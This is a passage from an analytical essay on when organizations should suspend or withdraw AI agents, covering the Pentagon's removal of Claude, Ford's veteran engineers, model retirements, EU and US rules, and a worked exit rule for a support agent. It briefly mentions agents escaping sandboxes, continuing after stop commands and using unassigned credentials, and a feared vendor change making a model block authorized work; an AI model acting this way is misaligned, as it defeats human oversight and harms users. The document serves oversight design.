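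The Pentagon removed Claude without having to show that it performed badly, and the public evidence on performance is contradictory. In March, Reuters' anonymous sources generally considered Claude better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. The sources in March had an interest in keeping a tool they knew, Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and new models had come out in the six months between the two accounts. A comparison on the same tasks could have settled the question, but neither side has published one.

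Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the military's unclassified platform, which could not run agents or read email. The comparison is therefore not strong evidence for Claude itself, because a better model on the same platform would not have closed the gap.

Some officials delayed the change because they expected the dispute to end. One agency's chief information officer planned to "slow-roll" the phase-out for that reason. Waiting made some sense, because an agency that dismantled its integrations and then returned to Claude would pay once to remove them and again to rebuild them. On March 26 a federal court in California paused the president's order, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, said it had restored Anthropic's products to their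 earlier status. Keeping an archive is cheaper than delaying. If an archive costs the support company $5,000 a year and would save $60,000 of rebuilding, it is worth keeping when the chance of returning within the year is above about 8%.

The courts then disagreed. On August 27 the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had retaliated unlawfully by labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

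On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorized. That fear concerned the vendor's future conduct, so an excellent performance record would not have addressed it.

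In October, seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to rehear the case and called the Pentagon's reasons a pretext (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. That lesson holds regardless of who was right, since the model might equally have fallen behind its competitors. He recalled in Fortune (2026) that when he first described the dependence to the defense secretary, it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership."

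### When the people have gone

The federal agencies replaced one model with another. Returning the work to people is harder if those who used to do it have left. Staff make up $260,000 of the support company's $400,000.

Ford is a well-known example, though many accounts of it are inaccurate. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that Ford had brought in 350 veteran engineers after its automated quality systems fell short. Ford added them over three years, and some came from suppliers, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) instead describes Ford as having let its veterans go and then put 350 of them back on quality in June. Ford's own statement, published in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, describes "internal promotions or new talent" and does not mention rehiring.

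Ford did not withdraw the AI either. Its best-known system uses smartphone cameras to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line and alerts a worker, who makes the correction. The system takes no further steps itself, so it is not an agent in the sense used here. Bloomberg reported that Ford's automated systems and 900 AI cameras had missed defects that experienced engineers caught, according to CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short*. Ford now has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants, and the engineers review designs, train younger colleagues and help reprogram its AI tools.

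Ford's experience is evidence of what an organization loses when experienced people leave. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that AI and a set of design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Many veterans had left before Ford could record their knowledge or use it to train its systems, according to Politis' *Ford Brings Back Veteran Human Engineers After AI Quality Systems Underdeliver*. Ford could not have bought that knowledge from a software vendor.

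If each of the 350 engineers cost $200,000 a year, together they would cost $70 million, about 1.5% of the $4.8 billion a year that recalls were costing Ford by mid-2024. Finding the right people was probably harder than paying them. Ford has since risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, but it also reorganized its engineering and manufacturing teams in 2023, so the engineers may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

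New staff may also need time to become as good as the former staff. Suppose the support company's former staff made serious errors in 1% of cases, and new staff would match the agent's 2% for half a year before reaching 1%. Returning to staff would then prevent $500,000 of errors in the first year instead of $1 million. L falls to $400,000 and the threshold rises to 100%, so withdrawal could not pay for itself within a year even if the company were certain. Over two years the threshold would be 40%.

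Surveys suggest that many employers regret cutting jobs. Illingworth cites a June 2026 survey by the recruitment company Robert Half, in which 32% of US hiring managers had rehired for a role they had cut because of AI. In an earlier survey by Orgvue, 39% of business leaders had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those (about 21% of all the leaders) admitted to wrong decisions. Neither figure measures how often employers withdrew the AI. Commonwealth Bank restored 45 jobs without announcing that it would remove its voice bot, and other employers may have done the same.

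In August 2026, TechRadar's *Meta thought AI could do the job instead of humans* discussed a Reuters report that Meta had once planned to replace 60% of its workforce with AI, including agents. Dropping that plan is not evidence that Meta withdrew any agents, since it could have kept every agent it was already running. If the staff stayed, though, Meta kept the people it would need if an agent failed.

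The support company could preserve some of its human fallback by sending 50 cases a week to staff. This would cost only about $5,000 a year in lost savings and would also provide the human baseline the company otherwise lacks. It would keep the procedures and training materials current, but 50 cases is only half of one person's work, so the company would still be nine people short if it had to remove the agent suddenly.

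### When the vendor ends the model

An organization can also lose the model its agent runs on while it is still satisfied with that model. OpenAI abruptly removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it only for paying users after many users complained. On January 29, 2026, it gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Developers could keep using the model through OpenAI's API for the time being.

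Business customers usually get longer notice. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In 2025, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before ending access to a preview of GPT-4.5. Amazon has promised at least six months on Bedrock, its service that resells several companies' models.

Sixty days is barely enough for a careful comparison, which requires about 3,000 cases from each model, based on the earlier figures. If each model handled half the support company's work, collecting the cases would take six weeks, and reviewing them would take three people, working full-time, more than eight weeks.

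A vendor can retire a model without showing that it performs badly, and a customer with a suitable contract can stop using one without proving anything either, but they differ in who pays for a mistake. A customer that wrongly drops a good model bears the switching cost itself, so it has reason to gather evidence first, which can take months. A vendor that retires a good model saves the expense of running it, while its customers pay to rewrite their prompts and retest their agents. If 1,000 customers each spent $120,000 on that work, the retirement would cost them $120 million, and the vendor would lose revenue only if some of them left.

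Vendors have good reasons to retire models. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, and the same chips could run better ones. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models about their preferences before retiring them. Preserving the weights would let Anthropic bring a model back, but it doesn't give customers the right to use it. Anthropic has kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users.

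A forced change is a good time to reconsider the whole arrangement. Suppose moving the support agent to the vendor's next model costs $120,000 and returning to staff costs $400,000. Since the company now has to spend at least $120,000 either way, returning to staff costs only $280,000 more, and the threshold falls from 50% to 38%. The relevant probability also changes. It is now the probability that the new model would be worse than staff, and the old model's record is only partial evidence about that.

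### What the EU Data Act changes

The European Union's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave cloud services. A provider can require at most two months' notice and normally has to complete the transfer within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until January 12, 2027, it can charge no more than its direct costs for switching. After that, it can't charge for switching at all, including for moving data out.

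The Act covers "data processing services", which it defines broadly enough to include software that a provider runs on shared computing resources and offers over the internet. It does not mention AI agents, but an agent that a vendor hosts and sells in this way probably qualifies, while one that a company runs on its own servers does not. Services built mainly for a single customer are exempt from the ban on switching charges, so the ban could exclude many of the agents that are hardest to replace.

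The support company would save little. If $5,000 of its $20,000 in data costs were export fees, the ban would lower the threshold by half a percentage point. The Act still allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so the company might have to pay the $60,000 fee. The Act also doesn't cover the cost of retesting or of training ten people.

The right to the data may matter more than the savings. A company can export its inputs, outputs and related metadata, but the provider can withhold its trade secrets. The provider might argue that these include the agent's intermediate steps, which an incident reviewer would most want to see. The company has at least 30 days after the transfer to retrieve its data, and then the provider must erase it. If the company has not copied its traces by then, it may lose its best way to find the customers whose contracts the agent wrongly cancelled.

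## Who should have to prove the case, and can the conditions be set before launch?

Even when a contract makes it cheap to leave a vendor, the company still has to decide who must show that leaving is justified. Suppose the support manager thinks the agent has become worse, the manager responsible for it (its owner) disagrees, and neither has reviewed enough cases to know. The company needs a rule for which of them must gather the evidence and whether the agent keeps working in the meantime.

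### Three ways to place the burden

Most organizations leave it to critics to show harm. This protects sound agents from weak complaints by people who would not have to pay for a replacement. But critics usually can't see the records of what the agent did, and a faulty agent can keep harming people while critics look for proof. In Idaho, outsiders spent about $440,000 to expose flaws that the state could probably have found for far less.

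An organization can instead require the owner to show regularly that the agent performs well. This is usually the cheapest way to get the evidence, because the owner has the traces and can get 1,400 cases reviewed for $14,000. But some good agents handle too few cases to provide enough evidence. An agent that handles 500 cases a year would take nearly three years to reach 1,400. If the organization removed it for lack of proof, its users would lose a useful service even though nobody had found anything wrong with it. Owners also have an interest in the result, so somebody else should choose and review the cases.

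Another arrangement lets either side have the agent suspended while someone gathers evidence. Suspension requires less proof than withdrawal because a mistaken suspension costs less. Suppose temporary cover costs the support company $4,000 a week more than its former staff did. Suspending a sound agent then costs $6,000 a week, because the company also loses the $2,000 the agent would have saved. Suspending a bad one avoids an $18,000 loss but costs $4,000 in cover, for a gain of $14,000. Suspension is worthwhile when the chance that the agent is bad exceeds 6/(6 + 14), or 30%, compared with 50% for returning the work to staff permanently.

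A needless suspension harms customers if it makes them wait longer for help. Opponents of the agent could also keep it switched off by making one complaint after another, so each suspension needs an end date, and a repeated complaint should require new evidence. The arrangement cannot work unless someone can do the agent's job while it is suspended.

For an agent that can do serious harm, the company should probably require the owner to produce routine evidence and let critics trigger a short suspension on much weaker evidence. Critics would only have to show that there is something to investigate.

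### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office scandal in Britain is an extreme example of what happens when the burden of proof falls on people who can't see the records. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated the money as missing and pursued the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, which turned out to have bugs that could create false shortfalls.

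English law once required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticized it as burdensome. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working, so the prosecution had to prove that a computer was reliable only after the defendant produced some evidence of a fault.

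This burden was heavier than it may seem, because the subpostmasters did not have the error logs, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it said the Post Office had effectively tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss that the accused had to explain. By then, 555 claimants had settled a civil case for £57.75 million, but roughly four fifths of that went on legal and funding costs.

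The presumption is defensible because most computer records are correct, and courts would waste a great deal of time if prosecutors had to prove that every bank's computer was sound. But even a system that is almost always right can be wrong in most of the cases that reach court. Suppose 12,000 branches use an accounting system. In one year, ten subpostmasters steal money, and a bug creates false shortfalls in 20 other branches. The system is right about more than 99.8% of branches, but two thirds of the shortfalls it reports are false.

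The convictions also had causes other than the presumption. The Post Office failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults, and many defendants pleaded guilty to avoid a harsher sentence. A different rule would have helped them only if it had also led to the disclosure of the error logs.

Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024, but excluded cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters in relation to benefit fraud, and critics accuse it of delaying its review of those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists had already proposed that anyone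 relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known errors.

The support company could make the same mistake on a small scale. If the agent records that a customer agreed to cancel, and the company assumes the record is right, the customer has to prove otherwise, possibly without a copy of the conversation. The company should check instead, because it has the full trace.

### Should open-ended agents be recalled?

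The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus wants vendors to bear the burden of proof for a whole class of agents. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) argued on October 10 that the current generation can't be trusted and should come off the market until it is fixed, "just like a car with defective brakes". He was responding to a New York Times report about rogue agents at Anthropic, which followed similar incidents at OpenAI. He asked the US government for a temporary recall.

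His best argument is that outsiders can't see how well the vendors control their agents. He quotes David Robinson, who had recently left the industry, as saying that outsiders might imagine a more robust safety setup than the one that exists. People harmed by an escaped agent may also never have agreed to use it, so vendors and their customers don't bear all the harm from a mistake.

The comparison with brakes is weaker. Engineers can usually identify a brake defect and test whether a repair has removed it. Marcus doesn't say what test an agent would have to pass, so nobody could tell when the recall should end. The number of incidents isn't such a test either. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) discusses an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents, most not known to have caused real-world harm. If 30,000 incidents occurred in 3 billion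 tasks, the rate would be one in 100,000, but in 3 million tasks it would be one in 100. Marcus dismisses the government's request for more disclosure as anemic, but vendors would have to disclose both numbers before anyone could calculate the rate.

A recall could still be justified without a known rate if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a recall would cost $50 billion in lost work and might prevent a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. It would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that disaster by more than one percentage point. People who accept this reasoning can still disagree about the recall if they estimate the danger differently.

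Others see frequent rollbacks as a normal part of learning to use agents. Greg Carlucci, the Gartner analyst who called a high rollback rate almost a positive, was discussing customer service, not Marcus's proposal, but his view implies that a company can deploy an imperfect agent, notice its faults and withdraw it for a while. Google's policy of rolling back on suspicion depends on the same idea. This approach works when failures are small, visible and reversible, but it is a poor argument for deploying an agent that could break into another company's computers, because a rollback would not undo the break-in.

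Both positions can therefore be right about different agents. The support agent has a fixed set of tools and probably isn't what Marcus means by "open-ended". A recall that included it would remove a useful service because of failures in very different systems.

In an August interview in Brangham's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026), Marcus had proposed a more gradual way to put the burden on vendors. Companies would have to follow evolving best practices, such as monitoring their agents and testing their sandboxes (the barriers meant to keep an agent away from the internet). Those that did not, and caused harm, would face criminal liability. A vendor could keep selling its agents as long as it could show that it had taken the required precautions.

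### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires little evidence for stopping a system, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. These duties cover high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. They probably would not cover an ordinary customer-support agent.

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work. The European Commission's *Article 20*, an online copy of the amended law, requires a provider to act when it has "reason to consider" that its system breaks the rules, even without an injury or proof. The European Commission's *Article 26* bases the deployer's duty on whether the system may present a risk even when people use it according to the instructions.

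| Who must act | What triggers the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Reason to consider that the system doesn't comply with the Act | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
| Deployer | Reason to consider that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use |
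| Provider | A serious incident that the system caused, or probably caused | Report it within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases |
| National authority | Sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk | Evaluate it and, if it breaks the rules, order its correction, withdrawal or recall |

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets reporting deadlines of ten days after a death and two days after a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission considers an indirect causal link sufficient to require a report.

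Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A hurried repair could destroy evidence. The safest course is to suspend the system, save a copy of it with its records, tell the authorities, and only then repair it.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short, because the support company's routine reviews could take 28 weeks to detect a rise in serious errors.

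In amendments signed on July 8, 2026, the European Union postponed the main duties. The rules for high-risk systems, including the duties to withdraw and to suspend, will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A deployer that has doubts about a hiring agent in December 2026 therefore has no duty under Article 26 to suspend it, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

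A high-risk system already in use when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely by launching early and changing little. That would be difficult with most agents because vendors update them often, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on August 2, 2030, even if they haven't changed.

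National authorities have had their enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Under *Article 79*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an authority that finds a breach can give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can step in and restrict or withdraw the system. Until the high-risk rules apply, it can use this power mainly against banned practices and transparency failures. The duty to report serious incidents is in a part of the Act that already applies, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect before December 2027.

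The Act also creates a presumption that a provider following an official harmonized standard meets the corresponding requirements, so a critic has to show otherwise. This is more defensible than the presumption in the Horizon cases because it applies only if the provider follows a published standard. But the standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published, and gives the delay as a reason for the new dates.

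### What US agencies had to stop using

US federal agencies have already faced a deadline of this kind. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave them 365 days to apply minimum safeguards to every high-impact use of AI. A use is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet them must "safely discontinue" the use.

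The memorandum puts the burden on the agency that uses the system. Missing safeguards are enough to justify withdrawing it, so nobody has to show that it is harmful. The agency also has to prepare an impact assessment that compares the system's expected benefits with the existing process, and an official has to sign to accept the risk. These requirements give the agency a baseline and a named decision-maker, both of which many companies lack.

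However, the agency decides for itself whether a use is high-impact. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, and an official who disagrees must explain why in writing. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), applies this presumption to many hiring tools. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Small, temporary pilots are exempt.

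FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done by the April 3, 2026 deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to a stage before deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, but did not say how many. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed both the monitoring protocols and the independent review as incomplete.

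Other agencies reclassified their systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot. These decisions may be correct, since an office assistant's output isn't usually the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassification removed the duty to have the safeguards, and the agencies decided this themselves.

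Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, did not answer FedScoop or publish an updated inventory. Homeland Security was still using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations. A rule requiring a system to stop by default therefore has little force unless somebody outside the agency checks, or the system's access expires automatically.

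Other official guidance is less strict. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary. It recommends that organizations decide in advance who is responsible for deactivating a system whose results don't match its intended use, and that they have a procedure for decommissioning systems safely. It also advises stopping deployment while severe harm is occurring or imminent. It doesn't set an error rate or a deadline.

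Australia has more specific instructions for government agencies. Under *Statement 36*, part of the Australian Government's technical standard for AI, agencies "should" automatically return to the last stable version after a critical failure of a kind they defined in advance. A person decides how to handle other failures. *Decommission*, the government's addendum about agents, uses the stronger word "must" for shutting an agent down, which includes dealing with its processes, memory, tools and logs. Neither document puts a duty on private companies, and among all these rules only the EU Act does.

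### An exit rule for the support agent

The support company will find it easiest to set its conditions before launch, when nobody has staked a reputation on the agent and the staff whose work provides the baseline are still there. For $30,000, the company can review 3,000 of their cases, which is enough to measure an error rate of 2% to within about half a percentage point. It can't get that information once the staff have left.

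The company starts by defining a serious error and giving examples. After launch, a quality manager who doesn't report to the agent's owner draws 200 random cases a week for review. The company then uses the sequential test described earlier, which compares a 2% error rate with a 3% rate. Managers don't need to do the calculation themselves, because they can look up the total number of serious errors found so far:

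| Cases reviewed | Agent passes | Keep reviewing | Suspend the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0–1 errors | 2–11 | 12 or more |
| 400 | 0–6 | 7–16 | 17 or more |
| 600 | 0–11 | 12–21 | 22 or more |
| 800 | 0–15 | 16–26 | 27 or more |
| 1,000 | 0–20 | 21–31 | 32 or more |

For an agent with a 3% error rate, the test takes a little over four weeks on average to reach a result, or slightly longer if the company checks the total only once a week. The test suspends about 80% of such agents and about 5% of agents whose error rate is still 2%.

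At $10 each, 200 reviews a week would cost $100,000 a year, which is everything the agent saves, so the company can't keep up that pace forever. But a test takes the same number of reviews at any pace, so a faster pace gives an earlier answer for the same money. The company should therefore review 200 cases a week until the agent passes, then drop to 50. It should return to 200 after every known update, or when the running chart of routine reviews described earlier reaches its lowest alarm level. With four updates and one or two false alarms, a year of reviews costs about $55,000. The company should decide before launch whether that is too much for an agent that saves $100,000.

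The complete rule also covers events that are too serious to wait for a statistical test:

| Condition | Action | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The error count reaches the suspension level | Suspend the agent the same day, for up to four weeks | Head of customer operations |
| The agent discloses a customer's data to someone else, uses a credential nobody assigned to it, sends over $5,000 to the wrong account, or continues after a stop command | Suspend it immediately, for at least two working days | Any shift supervisor |
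| Reviewers complete less than 90% of the planned reviews two weeks in a row | Let the agent's access expire until they catch up | Quality manager, who renews access weekly |
| Something alarming happens that is not on the list | Suspend the agent for up to two working days and record the reason | Any shift supervisor |
| The test gives no result in ten weeks | Decide in writing whether to continue | Head of customer operations |
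| A four-week suspension ends and the owner has produced no new evidence | Withdraw the agent | Head of customer operations |

The head of customer operations makes the final decision because the owner may be too committed to the agent. The company also names a deputy. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and how a problem reaches them.

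Failing the test doesn't automatically lead to withdrawal. If the company started with a 5% suspicion, a likelihood ratio of 16 raises it to about 46%, which is above the 30% threshold for suspension but just below the 50% threshold for returning the work to staff. During the suspension, the owner can have another 1,400 stored cases reviewed in about a week. If the new evidence moves the probability above 50%, the company should withdraw the agent. If the probability falls well below 30%, the agent can return. In between, the company can try to repair the agent and test it again. The review costs only $14,000, so if the owner doesn't obtain it, the company has reason to suspect that the owner expects a bad result.

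Because the agent's access expires without reviews, the company has a strong reason to do them. A week of routine reviews costs $500, while a week of suspension costs $6,000 if the agent is sound. *Who Can Say No?* proposed a similar expiry date for every agent, but here renewal requires evidence as well as a signature.

The rule will sometimes suspend a sound agent. With about six tests a year, this should happen roughly once every three and a half years, and a four-week suspension would cost $24,000. Suspensions for severe events could be more frequent. If the agent sent one customer's file to another in 1 in 10,000 cases, this would happen five times a year, and the five two-day suspensions would cost about $12,000. The company should find out before launch how often its staff make the same mistake. If staff make it just as often, the suspensions will limit the damage while somebody looks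 for the cause, but they are not evidence that staff would be safer.

### Loosening supervision in stages

An organization can also decide in advance when to reduce supervision. Suppose a clinic tries out an AI that prescribes treatments for mild skin conditions. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

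This puts the burden on the AI's supporters at the start, when least is known about it. But 100 patients provide little evidence about uncommon errors. If the AI made a serious error in 2% of cases, there would be a 13% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients. By the 500th patient, a 2% rate would be almost impossible to miss, provided the reviewers recognized the errors, but there would still be a 61% chance that a dangerous mistake affecting one patient in 1,000 had not yet occurred.

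The number of patients also measures experience, not accuracy. A physician might correct ten of the first 100 prescriptions or none, and those results should not lead to the same next stage. The support company avoids this problem by reducing its reviews only after the agent passes. The clinic could likewise set a maximum number of corrections for each stage, and a number at which physicians go back to approving every prescription.

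### Can people get around the rule?

An owner who knows the threshold can try to stay below it without improving the agent. If reviewers reclassify a third of serious errors as minor, a 3% rate of serious errors looks like 2%. The owner could also have the agent pass its hardest cases to staff. The federal agencies that relabeled their systems show how tempting it can be to change a category, even if some of them were right to. The company can make this harder by having a second reviewer check some cases without knowing the first verdict, and by recording how many cases the agent hands over. It can't rule out manipulation completely, because people have to judge what counts as serious.

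The baseline can also become outdated, for example if customers start bringing harder problems. Sending 50 random cases a week to staff would eventually reveal this, but staff would handle only 200 cases in a typical four-week test, too few for a reliable comparison. Comparing error rates separately for easy and hard cases is faster. The company should revise the baseline on fixed dates and never during a test, because otherwise an owner whose agent is about to fail would have an incentive to revise it.

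No list of severe events will be complete. Before 2026, few companies would have thought to include an agent escaping from its sandbox. M-25-21 requires agencies to design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, but it can't specify those circumstances in advance. The exit rule therefore lets any shift supervisor suspend the agent for a reason not on the list. A mistaken two-day suspension costs about $2,400, so the company can afford several a year. If supervisors use this power every week, either the agent or the list needs attention.

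The most difficult objection is that strict consequences discourage people from reporting problems. If one report can shut down an agent that a whole team relies on, an employee who notices a misdirected file may fix it quietly. Marcus's proposal for criminal liability has the same weakness, because a company that fears prosecution has a reason not to record problems. The EU's reporting deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has less to report. The Act's separate duty to monitor is meant to prevent this, but a regulator will have trouble proving that a company should have noticed an incident.

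The company can reduce the problem by making the first consequence of a report mild. A two-day suspension is much less threatening to a team than permanent removal, and the company can promise not to punish anyone who reports their own mistake. It should also detect some events automatically. Software can log every use of an unassigned credential and every payment above $5,000, so nobody has to decide whether to report a tool that a colleague likes. Misleading answers to customers are harder to detect automatically, so the company still depends on random reviews and people's willingness to report them.
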